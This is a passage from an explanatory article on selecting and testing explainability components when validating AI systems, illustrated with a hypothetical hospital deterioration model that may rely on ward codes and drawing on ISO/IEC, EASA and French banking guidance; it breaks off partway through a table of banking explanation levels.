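# Choosing an explainability component for the validation of an AI system

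## What an explainability component is and when it is chosen

An explainability component is the part of an AI system, or of its test equipment, that shows people why the system behaves as it does. It can be a program that scores how much each input contributed to a decision, or one that searches for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. It can also be the model itself, if the model is simple enough to read. Developers use these components to find bugs, and doctors or loan officers use them to decide how much to rely on a recommendation. A validation team judges whether a system is fit for its intended use. The model has usually passed its accuracy tests by then, so the team has the narrower task of finding out whether it reaches correct answers for the wrong reasons.

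Hospitals have met this problem with models that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These models use the electronic record, which contains clinicians' reactions as well as the patient's physiology. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, the order itself predicts sepsis. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affected an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the condition above a random patient who does not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but only 0.47 after excluding predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. Much of its limited predictive ability seems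 to have come from clinicians' existing suspicions. The size of the drop is only a rough guide, because shortening the time window also changes which patients remain and how many of them develop sepsis. In a similar test, an updated version's AUROC barely changed, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, so a finding about one version may not apply to the next.

A leakage check would not flag the doctor's order, because it looks for information that was unavailable at the moment of prediction, and the order was available. Validation at another hospital can miss the problem too, since doctors there also order tests when they are worried. Yang and colleagues add that a ranking of inputs by importance cannot establish how much the clinicians' judgment contributed. A further test on a well-chosen subset of predictions exposed the weakness in the early model. To be worth adding, an explainability component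 has to offer something that such testing does not, for instance by pointing to a suspect input that nobody had thought to test.

### The hospital example

A hypothetical hospital is specifying a model for its general wards. The model scores each patient's risk of deterioration from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm at 50. Its inputs include heart rate, lactate (a substance in the blood that tends to rise when tissues run short of oxygen) and ward code (the label for the patient's ward in the record). The validators suspect that the model relies on the ward code.

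They have good grounds. Some wards take sicker patients, so the ward code predicts deterioration in the training data. The code is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in training but not reliably in use. If the hospital renumbers its wards or moves a specialty to another floor, the code no longer indicates the same risk, even though patients' bodies work as before. A patient getting worse on a quiet ward might score 45 with blood values that would have scored 60 elsewhere, so no alarm would sound.

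*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a real model of this type, which adds up many small decision trees to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Its developers trained it on demographics, vital signs, laboratory values and documentation from 901,491 admissions at seven hospitals. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared it with five other scores across 362,926 patient encounters. It came first with an AUROC of 0.895, against 0.831 for the National Early Warning Score, which uses no AI. Such a comparison shows a hospital which score ranks patients best. It could not rule out the suspected ward code flaw in the invented model, because a model with that flaw would also do well as long as each ward in the test data kept its usual kind of patient.

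### The basic terms

The most useful common vocabulary comes from TS 6254, a technical specification on the explainability of machine learning (ISO/IEC, 2025). The first edition, published in September 2025, offers guidance. It defines terms, then covers the objectives of different stakeholders, the life cycle of an AI system, a taxonomy of explanation needs and forms, and a long catalogue of methods. An annex covers concerns and limitations.

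ISO/IEC define explainability as the property that enables "a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A reason can be a rationale, which identifies causes that actually affected the decision, or a justification, which is information that would be enough to choose the decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a patient on a ward for high-risk patients has a lactate of 4.5 millimoles per litre, more than double the usual upper limit. The model gives a score of 71 and the alarm sounds. "Lactate is very high" would justify the alarm to any doctor, but if the model reached 71 mainly through the ward code, the ward code is the rationale. ISO/IEC count either one as an explanation if it is in a form that humans can understand. A supplier could therefore meet the definition without showing validators what caused the model's decisions, so a purchaser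 who wants rationales has to ask for them specifically.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. It is not among the thirty terms that ISO/IEC define, but they do define a related idea, behavioural accuracy, which is the agreement between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system makes. An explanation can have high behavioural accuracy and still be unfaithful. Suppose the rule "alarm when lactate exceeds 4" reproduces the model's decision for 970 of 1,000 test patients, a behavioural accuracy of 97 per cent. If nearly all the patients with high lactate are on two wards, a model that reads only the ward code would produce almost the same alarms. The rule would be an unfaithful account of that model, and nobody would notice until the hospital moved those patients.

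The way developers produce explanations can also stop them from matching what the model does. Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI*, imagine a self-driving car with a second model that explains the driving model's decisions. Training can push the second model towards explanations that users prefer. It may then produce an explanation that the car stopped for a red light when in fact the car stops whenever it rains.

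A local explanation describes how a model arrived at a single prediction, and a global explanation describes how it arrives at its predictions in general. The hospital's validators need both, because a local explanation can show whether a prediction of 71 for one patient depends on the ward code, and a global explanation can show how widely the code affects predictions. A post hoc explanation comes from analysing a model after training. An inherently interpretable model needs no such analysis, because people can follow its criteria and decision process in its structure. Access to a model's structure is not enough to make it interpretable, since, as ISO/IEC note, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible even to someone who can inspect all of it.

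That note helps clarify the phrase "black box", for which ISO/IEC give two terms. Outsiders can obtain only the outputs of a closed box. The structure of an opaque box is unintelligible even to those who can see it. A neural network that the hospital trains itself is opaque but open, since its engineers can read every number in it. A model bought as an online service may be closed even if it is just a one-page points table. A contract can give the hospital access to a closed model's structure, but that structure will still be unintelligible if the model is also opaque.

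TS 6254 does not define validation or verification, and their meaning comes from general quality standards. *Validation*, an entry in the vocabulary of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), gives the ISO definition: confirmation, through objective evidence, that a product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. For medical devices, Team-NB's *What is the difference between verification and validation* explains that verification checks whether the manufacturer has made the device correctly, while validation checks whether the device does what it is meant to do. At the hospital, verification would confirm that the alarm sounds at 50, as specified, and validation would check whether it finds deteriorating patients on the wards where staff will use it. Machine learning engineers also use "validation data" to mean data for tuning a model during development. The AI terminology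 standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), distinguishes these from test data, which are used to assess the final model. A good result on validation data is therefore not evidence that the system has been validated for its intended use at the hospital.

### Two roles during verification and validation

The part of ISO/IEC TS 6254 on verification and validation has separate headings for "evaluation of the explainability component" and "explainability's contribution to evaluation". The component is therefore both something to test and a tool for testing the rest of the system. The headings for design and development and for deployment are paired in the same way.

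Suppose the component reports that the ward code hardly matters. The model may ignore the code, or the component may have missed its influence; the report would look the same either way. To judge how likely each explanation is, the team first needs to know how the component performs on models that the team has deliberately made to rely on the ward code, a technique known as planting a fault. Say that the component detects the planted fault in 7 models out of 10 and gives a false alarm on 1 sound model in 10. If the validators initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the real model relies on the code, a clean report should lower their estimate to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.9), or 25 per cent. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't rule out the fault. Without the trial on planted faults, the validators could not work out how much the report should change their estimate.

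A companion draft, DTS 42119-3, places explanation methods within verification and validation more explicitly. ISO/IEC (2025) list SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that score each input, as examples of evaluation methods alongside cross-validation and counterfactual analysis, and describe this kind of analysis as a complement to testing. The draft has limited authority because it went back to committee in October 2025 after a ballot.

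### What a late choice forecloses

ISO/IEC 22989 divides the life of an AI system into inception, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation and monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation and retirement. Waiting until verification and validation, when the validators begin work, to choose an explanation method rules out several options.

At inception, the hospital decides whether to build or buy the system, and on what terms. This is the easiest time to ask for a readable model and to secure access to the model's weights (the numbers it has learned) and gradients (which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly). If the hospital buys a model without this access, it can later use only methods that alter the inputs and measure how the score changes.

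During design and development, the engineers fix the architecture. Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, recommend inherently interpretable models wherever performance allows, and they place the choice of model and explanation method in the design phase. Changing to a readable model after training means retraining and repeating the accuracy tests, which few projects will do just to get an explanation. Gomes and colleagues describe another choice at this stage, between training a model to give explanations along with its decisions and adding an observer that builds explanations from values it reads in the model's layers. They expect built-in explanations to stay truthful because they are tied to the model's own working, but a validation team would still have to test this. The observer works only if somebody has arranged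 to expose and log the intermediate values it needs.

The engineers also decide at this stage which data to keep. Many methods explain a case by comparing it with other inputs, known as reference data, and the choice of reference data can change the explanation. If the reference patients for the score of 71 come from all over the hospital, the method can detect the influence of the ward code, but if they all come from the patient's own ward, the code is the same for everyone and the method will attribute none of the score to it. A team that kept only a convenient sample, or deleted the training records when the project closed, may have no suitable reference patients.

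Verification and validation can require a lot of computing. A method that runs the model 1,000 times for each explanation needs ten million runs to cover 10,000 test patients. On a single machine, that takes a little over a day at a hundredth of a second per run, and almost four months at one second per run. ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3 advises organisations to identify the scope of their analysis before they start, so that the necessary resources are available.

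After deployment, the hospital often needs to know why a particular alarm did or did not sound last month. It can find out only if the system logged the model version and the inputs as they stood at that moment. Hospital databases change as results arrive and staff correct entries, and Yang and colleagues warn that final values cannot replace the values visible earlier. Continuous validation and re-evaluation also require explanations that can be compared over time. If the ward code seems to matter more this year than last, the team must be able to rule out a change in the explanation method or its reference data.

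A team can often wait for a prototype before choosing among post hoc methods, though it cannot delay the choice between a readable model and an opaque one in the same way. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), a study of requirements engineering that draws on work at Daimler Truck, notes that stakeholders often struggle to say what explanations they need when analysts first ask. A method chosen on a poor guess may serve nobody. Choosing late can rule out some options, but mostly by limiting access and storage, which a team can reserve before it knows which method it will use.

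### Validators, operators and people affected by decisions

Different people want different things from the same explainability component. ISO/IEC contrast a developer, who can change the system and so benefits from an explanation of its inner workings, with a loan applicant, who needs an explanation based on things they can understand and control. They accept that an explanation for the applicant can put comprehension ahead of faithfulness. A validator cannot accept this, because leaving out the ward code to make an explanation clearer would hide the fault.

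At the hospital, a nurse who hears the alarm at night wants to know within seconds which signs to check. A patient moved to intensive care because of the alarm may later want the reasons in plain language. The validators want to know what happens to the score across thousands of patients when only the ward code changes, and they can wait overnight for the result. Ramachandram and colleagues describe a similar case in stroke care, where detailed explanations of a scan could delay treatment and hospitals often settle for quicker, more targeted ones. An explanation designed for that setting will usually have too little detail for validation.

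Clinicians who join the validation team bring knowledge that the engineers lack, but that knowledge can also mislead them. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which laypeople based their trust on how faithfully an explanation represented the model, while experts based theirs on how well it matched what they already knew. Such an expert would approve "lactate is very high" because it is sound medicine, and would not notice the ward code. In the version of TS 6254 that ISO/IEC (2025) circulated in March 2025, the annex on limitations has headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. A hospital that lets its doctors judge the explanations should therefore include some from models with a planted fault, without telling the doctors which ones.

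## From validation questions to requirements on explanations

An explanation requirement is a testable statement of what an explanation must show, to whom, in what form and how reliably. A validation team can write one in five steps. It lists the system's intended uses and hazards, states the claim that validation must support, writes down the question whose answer could undermine that claim, and checks whether ordinary testing answers the question. The team takes the fifth step, writing the requirement, only if testing doesn't answer the question adequately.

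### Five steps from hazard to requirement

The hospital with the suspect ward code intends its model for adults on general wards, where an alarm prompts a nurse to check the patient, and not for deciding who gets an intensive care bed. The main hazard is that a patient deteriorates without an alarm. Another is that repeated false alarms lead nurses to ignore later ones. The intended use determines the conditions the model must work under. This hospital renumbers its wards every few years, so the model must keep working after each renumbering.

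The team derives a claim from the hazard of a missed alarm, namely that the score depends on the patient's condition and will still mean the same thing when the wards change. A claim such as "the model is safe" would be too vague, because no single finding would contradict it.

The team then looks for a finding that would defeat the claim. A validation question is one whose answer would change the verdict on the model, such as "Does the model use the ward code, and for which patients?" The team can check whether a question qualifies by imagining the possible answers. If the code shifts scores on every ward, the hospital will send the model back for retraining. If it shifts scores on only one small ward, the hospital might exclude that ward from the intended use. "Which input matters most on average?" fails the check because the verdict would be the same whether the answer was lactate or heart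 rate.

Ordinary testing can settle many validation questions. Accuracy figures cannot settle this one while each ward keeps treating its usual kind of patient, but old records might. If the hospital moved a specialty to another ward three years ago and trained the model only on later patients, the team can test the model on records from before the move, when the same ward codes indicated different kinds of patient.

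Without such records, the team can take each test patient, replace the ward code with every other code in turn, and see how the score changes. This swap test takes little effort and requires only the ability to run the model, so it should come before anything more elaborate. However, some altered records describe patients who could not exist, such as a man on the gynaecology ward, and the model's response to them may mean little. The test also misses information about the ward that reaches the model through other inputs. For example, bed type and the time between nursing observations might together identify the ward almost as well as the code does. A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs of inputs, far too many for the team to check one by one for such combinations.

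That gap is the reason to write an explanation requirement. The component has to find ward effects that the swap test misses. The table compares a bad requirement with one the hospital could use.

| | Bad requirement | Good requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The model shall be explainable." | "The component shall report how many points of a score come from the ward code and other administrative inputs, such as bed type." |
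| Scope | Not stated, so one well-chosen example would do | Every test patient who scores between 35 and 65 |
| Audience | Anyone from a nurse to an engineer | The validation team, before deployment |
| Tolerance for error | Not stated, so a wrong explanation passes | Within 2 points of the true effect, on models with a planted ward effect |
| Pass criterion | Not stated, so the supplier decides | Flags at least 9 in 10 models with a planted ward effect of 5 points or more, and at most 1 in 10 sound models |

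The numbers come from the hazard. In the earlier example, the ward code lowered the score of a patient on a quiet ward by 15 points. An effect of that size can change the alarm only for patients within 15 points of the threshold of 50, so the range is 35 to 65. If the component reports larger effects, the team should widen the range. Suppose the hospital's clinicians decide to tolerate shifts of less than 5 points. With an error of up to 2 points, a reported effect of 8 means a true effect of at least 6, while a reported effect between 3 and 7 leaves open whether the true effect is tolerable.

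The pass criterion depends on how much reassurance the team wants from a clean report. After a clean report from the component that caught 7 planted faults in 10, there was a 25 per cent chance that the model relied on the ward code. With the same starting probability and rate of false alarms, a component has to catch 9 in 10 to reduce that chance to 10 per cent, because 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) is 10 per cent.

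Published templates for explainability requirements tend to leave out this kind of reliability. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2019 template by Köhl and colleagues, which has slots for the system, the target group, the context and the aspect that needs explaining. A hospital could fill in every slot and still accept a component that is wrong half the time. A later model reduces the definition of such requirements to four questions: who needs the explanation, what is explained, in what situation, and who or what explains it.

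*Explainable software systems* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2022) treats explainability as a non-functional requirement, meaning a quality of the system rather than one of its functions. Engineers have to refine such a quality from an abstract goal, such as "the model shall be explainable", into concrete design choices, and then find a way to evaluate the result. The law requires some explanations whether or not a validation question calls for them, and the team should list those separately.

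### When outcome testing is enough

Some researchers think most teams should stop at ordinary testing. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) describe how current explanation techniques fail in ways that cause problems for decisions about individual patients, despite the hope that explanations will win health workers' trust and make AI decisions transparent. They instead recommend rigorous internal and external validation, meaning tests on patients like those the model learned from and on patients from elsewhere. They also caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

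Several findings and arguments support them. According to *To explain or not to explain?* (2022), some experimental evidence suggests that explanations may not make users more likely to follow a system's predictions, and may make wrong predictions harder to recognise. Clinicians may also mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* reports a related argument by Babic and colleagues, who call the false impression that a post hoc explanation has made a black box clearer "ersatz understanding". *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) still lists instability, limited fidelity to the model and insufficient clinical validation among the weaknesses of current approaches.

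The main reply is that tests can miss faults that the training data and the test data share. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying the “Right” Level of Explanation in a Given Situation* that average accuracy on test data does not reveal bias or a failure to generalise, and that explanations can help locate the inputs on which a model performs badly. External validation partly answers this objection. It would probably expose a model's reliance on the ward code, because another hospital's codes mean something else. It is less likely to expose a model that relies on doctors' suspicions, as the early Epic Sepsis Model seems to have done.

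*Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two models that had similar accuracy but weighted their inputs differently. Both neural networks predicted whether an intensive care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The developers trained them on 1,839 admissions and tested them on 231. One was right 86.5 per cent of the time and the other 87.1 per cent, and both had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94. McDermid's team then applied DeepLIFT, a method that scores each input by comparing the network's activity with its activity on a reference input. The first network gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity and relied more on inputs a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths. The second gave more weight to age and gender.

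This is good evidence that similar accuracy can hide different reasoning, provided that DeepLIFT described both networks correctly. It is not evidence that the second network was faulty, because age may be medically relevant. McDermid and colleagues also warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because a model that ignores a protected characteristic can still discriminate. The finding gives a regulator a reason to test both networks separately on older and younger patients, and on men and women.

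The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Ghassemi and colleagues are mainly concerned with a doctor who must decide about one patient, while a validation team can study thousands of patients before anyone uses the model. Outcome testing is the better way to find out how often the model is right, for which groups, and whether it works at another hospital. Whether the alarms help patients should also be tested, in a trial on the wards. A nurse deciding whether to believe an alarm gains little from a post hoc explanation that nobody has tested for that purpose.

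Explanations are more useful when the relevant outcomes do not exist yet. If the hospital plans to renumber its wards next spring, it has no data from after the change, but it can use an explanation now to find out whether the model depends on the ward codes. Explanations can also suggest what to test, as in the ventilator example.

Investigating a single failure is harder for both sides. Average results cannot show why one patient's alarm did not sound, so an investigator needs a local explanation, and an unfaithful one could mislead the investigator. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations that come from the decision process itself from rationalisations built by observing the model from outside. A rationalisation may fit the observed behaviour but have little to do with the fault, and the reader may be unable to tell. They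 therefore want explanations of the first kind for forensic and compliance work. A hospital that expects to investigate individual alarms has a reason to prefer a readable model.

### How engineers find out what people need

To write a good requirement, engineers have to learn what validators and clinicians are worried about. *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?* (Klünder, 2025) compares three ways of asking, tested at a large German IT consulting company that uses web-based personnel management software. Two focus groups of six people met for just over 70 minutes each, 18 people were interviewed, mostly for 10 to 20 minutes, and 188 gave usable answers to an online survey. Interviews produced the highest number of distinct needs per participant for the time spent. The survey produced the most needs overall, but many were duplicates. People also named more needs, and more varied ones,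 when they spoke freely before seeing a checklist of explanation types.

A longer list of needs is not always better. Klünder mentions that earlier research found a "why-not mentality", in which people tend to accept any explanation they are offered because they see no downside. A validation team can guard against this by asking which verdict each explanation would change. The study also involved ordinary office software its users already knew, so its results may not carry over to an unfamiliar AI system.

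Asking clinicians directly what explanations they would need did not work at a Norwegian hospital. For 18 months, Sporsem's team followed the developers of a model that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The team also observed clinicians for 73 hours. When the developers asked about explanations, the clinicians struggled to answer, even with mock-ups in front of them. The developers then showed them unexplained predictions for real infants, each time after the clinicians had made their own decision about treatment.

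For the second infant, the model predicted a 1 per cent risk, but the clinicians were slightly worried, and one asked to see what in the video the prediction was based on. The developers also watched three clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip until they all saw the same sign. In response, the developers built a graph of predicted risk for each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the suspicious parts. For the eighth infant, the model predicted a 76 per cent risk, but the clinicians had judged the risk low. They watched the video again and did another movement assessment. They still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

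Sporsem and colleagues conclude that observation and prototypes reveal needs that experts cannot put into words. The study covered only nine infants, and it measured success by whether clinicians trusted the system and used its output, which is not enough for validation. The graph shows when the predicted risk rises, but not which features of the video cause the rise. If the model relied on the type of camera, clinicians could still find a clenched fist in the highlighted clip and agree with the prediction. The developers originally wanted to know which patterns the model used so that they could judge for themselves whether it was safe. They later decided that they had wrongly projected this wish onto the clinicians, but the wish itself was reasonable and close to what a validation team would want.

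The two studies are compatible because Klünder did not test observation, and clinicians who have never used a model have less to say in an interview than employees discussing familiar software. A hospital could hold short interviews about hazards at the start, then watch validators work with a prototype before finalizing the details of the requirement.

*Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* followed requirements through later stages, with eight practitioners at Daimler Truck who thought aloud as they worked on a real driver-assistance feature. Different groups gathered requirements through interviews, brainstorming or an analysis of the user's tasks. The reshuffled groups then wrote up the requirements as structured sentences, use case diagrams or graphs of competing goals. Finally, they checked the requirements through user feedback, walkthroughs or a comparison with regulations.

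From the start, participants understood the word "explanation" differently depending on their background. When brainstorming, they drifted towards more familiar subjects such as performance. Structured sentences allowed more detail, but the participants did not know how to make the requirements measurable, and the use case diagrams lacked acceptance criteria. *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* reports that by the last stage, participants often discussed wording instead of whether the explanations helped anyone understand or decide. These are preliminary results from eight people at one company, with no comparison group that started from hazards. They suggest that a team should agree on its pass criterion early, because the initial vagueness persisted to the end.

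### Published ways of matching needs to methods

Once a team has a requirement, it needs candidate methods, and some published frameworks suggest them based on who needs the explanation. McDermid and colleagues list stakeholders (such as regulators, accident investigators and expert users) and purposes (such as confidence, compliance and challenging a decision), and suggest methods for each combination. The hospital's validators most resemble a regulator approving a system before deployment. For that case, McDermid and colleagues suggest readable models, adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake) and the training cases that most influenced the model. They mark explanations of single predictions as not applicable, which would leave out half of the ward code question, namely which patients the code affects.

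*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) treats validators as a separate audience from developers, operators and people affected by decisions. It presents four of its six families of methods as suitable for validators, so its framework does little to narrow the choice.

Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, use the application and the audience to choose properties of explanations instead of methods. Their six desiderata are faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability, actionability and scalability. For a safety-critical medical system under audit, their chart points to faithfulness, robustness, verifiability and scalability. The list is sensible, but verifiability can be misleading. They define it as how easily people can compare an explanation with expert knowledge, so "lactate is very high" would do well whether or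 not it was faithful.

Other frameworks describe the methods themselves. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes a standard sheet for each method with five parts: functional requirements, operational requirements, usability, safety and validation. The functional part covers how much computation the method needs and what assumptions it relies on, such as whether inputs must be independent of one another. The independence assumption matters at the hospital, where lactate and ward code are correlated. Sokol and Flach also recommend stating whether a sheet describes the theory or an actual program, because an implementation can lose properties that the theory guarantees.

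Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021) object in *How to choose an Explainability Method?* that such sheets mix the properties of a method with the needs of its users. Instead, they have experts complete an identity card for each method, and stakeholders answer a questionnaire used to fill in a separate needs card. An expert compares the cards and records the reasons for the choice, including its disadvantages. No formula links the cards, because one property can serve several needs and one need can depend on several properties.

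Beaudouin and colleagues add the question of whether an explanation is worth having. Their three steps are to describe the context, examine the available tools, and choose the form and detail of the explanations in the light of their costs. They identify seven costs:

- design and integration
- lower accuracy, if the team gives up a better model for a more explainable one
- storing decision logs, which can conflict with privacy rules
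- disclosure of trade secrets
- help for people who want to game the system
- precedents that limit later decisions
- a later launch

At the hospital, the first three are likely to matter most, along with trade secrets if the hospital buys the model. Beaudouin and colleagues argue that explanations are worth providing only when the benefits exceed the costs, but give no method for quantifying either.

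Few of these frameworks have been through a practical trial, as the table shows.

| Framework | What the team gets | What its creators tried it on |
|---|---|---|
| McDermid and colleagues | Candidate methods for each stakeholder and purpose | The ventilator networks, as an illustration; the mapping comes from professional experience |
| Dhar and colleagues | Methods that suit each audience | An imagined case |
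| Krutský and colleagues | A short list of properties to look for | A worked example about software that detects cheating in exams |
| Sokol and Flach | A standard description of each method | LIME |
| Vermeire and colleagues | A card for the method and a card for the need | Real use cases for the needs card, but not yet for the matching |
| Beaudouin and colleagues | A level of explanation that is worth its cost | No reported trial |

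None of these trials compared teams that used a framework with teams that chose a method without one, or checked whether the chosen method found more faults. For the ward code, the most practical combination is a needs card to record the requirement and a fact sheet to rule out methods whose assumptions do not fit the data. The hospital would still have to test the remaining methods on models with a planted ward effect, because no framework can predict which will catch 9 in 10.

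## What regulators and standards ask for

A team that has written its own explanation requirements must also check them against the rules of its sector. The EU AI Act is binding law, but its duties to explain mainly serve the organisations that use a system and the people affected by its decisions. Aviation guidance and a French banking paper focus more on validators, but neither is legally binding. None of the regimes in the table requires or forbids a particular explanation method.

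| Regime | Status in October 2026 | Must validators receive explanations? | What kind? | Does it name methods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation | Guidance, with detailed specifications proposed | Yes, under the guidance | Of the whole model, of single outputs, or both | As examples |
| French banking | Discussion document from 2020 | Proposed for solvency models | Full review of code, data and model | As examples |
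| US and UK banking | Supervisory guidance | Not explicitly | Evidence that the model's design is sound | No |
| US medical devices | Draft guidance and general principles | No | Information for users and the regulator's reviewers | No |
| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | No | Information for users and affected people | No |
| ISO/IEC draft on verification and validation analysis | Unpublished | No | Left to the organisation | As examples |

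### Aviation

Aviation engineers certify conventional software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, and back again. For example, a reviewer can find the lines of code that lower the landing gear. Engineers can't trace a neural network this way, because nobody can find the weights that implement a requirement such as "recognise a runway from three kilometres away". As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out, a neural network's behaviour comes from its training process and its weights, and the requirements document specifies neither.

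EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, addresses this gap in its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, whose second issue came out in March 2024. EASA does not present the paper as definitive guidance, but it can apply the contents to a particular project, for example through a Certification Review Item, a document used to settle how an applicant will handle an unusual certification question.

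The paper distinguishes two kinds of explainability. Operational explainability is for pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users, and EASA treats it as a matter of human factors. "Development and post-ops" explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators, who need a deeper view of the design. A validation team is part of this second group. EASA expects to require this kind of explainability at every level of automation, and to adjust the demands mainly according to how critical the system is.

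Under EASA's scheme, an applicant needs learning assurance before explanations. Learning assurance is evidence that the data, training and testing have produced a model that performs as intended. EASA considers explainability impractical without it, but accepts that learning assurance may not make the inside of a complex model transparent enough.

Nine objectives follow, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-09. The first three cover the choice of an explanation method. In a hypothetical example, a network finds the runway in camera images. Almost all its training images show mown grass on both sides of the runway, so the validators suspect that it relies on the grass.

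- **EXP-01, who needs explanations.** The applicant lists everyone other than end users who needs explanations at any stage of the life cycle, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise. The validators would go on this list, along with any assumption that they can read the output of a particular tool.
- **EXP-02, what they need.** The applicant describes the need of each group. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect bias left in the model, and support the claim that it has no unintended behaviour. Reliance on grass would be an unintended behaviour.
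- **EXP-03, which methods meet the need.** The applicant identifies and documents methods that explain the model as a whole, its individual outputs, or both.

EASA's examples of methods for explaining a whole model include visualizing what the network's filters respond to and searching for the images that activate them most strongly. Its examples for explaining a single output include saliency maps, which mark the influential parts of an image, and local approximation, which approximates the model's behavior around one case. EASA calls these examples illustrative because they apply mainly to networks that process images and will change as research advances. The applicant therefore chooses the method and must argue that it meets the need.

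The weakness of the nine objectives is that none sets an acceptable error rate for explanations or requires a trial on planted faults. An applicant could document a saliency method, show maps that highlight the tarmac, and appear to meet EXP-03 even if the method tends to miss the influence of grass. A validation team should add its own pass criterion, as the hospital did for ward effects.

The other six objectives concern what the system measures and records in service. EXP-04 requires it to indicate the level of confidence in its output. EXP-05 to EXP-07 require it to monitor whether its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, and whether its outputs and confidence levels stay within specified limits. EXP-08 adds the monitoring results to the recorded data. EXP-09 requires the applicant to record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, and to provide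 a way to retrieve that data.

EASA intends the records to help operators monitor the safety of their own flights, designers look for drift away from the conditions they assumed, and investigators reconstruct accidents. After an accident, the data should be enough to rebuild the sequence of inputs and outputs and to show where communication between the system and its user broke down. An airborne system needs to store this data in memory that can survive a crash.

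#### The proposed specifications and what followed

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA presents as aviation's response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements apply to aviation through aviation safety rules, which Article 108 of the Act amends. The public had three months to comment, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

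The proposal keeps much of the earlier structure. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) lists AI assurance, human factors and ethics among the proposal's areas of focus. The *Concept Paper* puts explainability for engineers under AI assurance and explainability for operators under human factors, so both fit naturally into the new framework. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA names explainability as a key element of the framework and describes classifying systems by their level of authority, with safety impact as a further criterion for how much assurance they need.

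The biggest change is in legal standing. EASA can currently invoke the *Concept Paper* project by project, whereas the new specifications would form one framework for every aviation sector. An applicant with evidence organised under EXP-01 to EXP-09 should check it against the proposed wording, because some objectives may change.

The specifications also need a second proposal to connect them to existing rules for aircraft, air traffic management and other fields. EASA planned to issue it in 2026. In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed the first proposal among its recent work but not a second. On explanations, EASA asks in this paper only that their level be "fit for the safety and operational context".

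In the same paper, EASA says an AI-based tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk if an approved organisation relies on it for safety work without fully and independently verifying its output. A team that relies on an AI-based explainability component to approve a model may therefore also have to show that the component is reliable.

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the *Concept Paper* on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be far away or absent. If no operator is present to read an explanation, the explanations that engineers and investigators can obtain would matter more.

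EUROCAE, which develops technical standards for aviation, has been aiming to finish ED-324, its standard for AI, in December 2026. The UK CAA's *UK Special Condition Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* draws on EASA's framework, including its explainability block. Authorities use special conditions to add requirements for features that the normal specifications do not cover, and the CAA considers the current specifications for smaller aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning.

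### Banking

The ACPR, which supervises French banks and insurers, makes the clearest statement about validators. Its discussion document *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020) proposes four levels of explanation. The ACPR published it for public consultation, so it is not binding.

| Level | Question it answers | How a bank or insurer can provide it | Examples of recipients |
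|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observation | What is the algorithm for, and how does it work in outline? | Watch how outputs vary with inputs, or read an information sheet | A customer offered compensation |
| 2. Justification | Why does it produce this result? | Simplify a deeper explanation, perhaps adding a counterfactual, or train the model to give reasons | A customer offered an insurance quote; the board approving a solvency model |
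| 3. Approximation | How does the algorithm work, as far as analysis can infer? | Apply explanation methods to the model and study its structure | An auditor |
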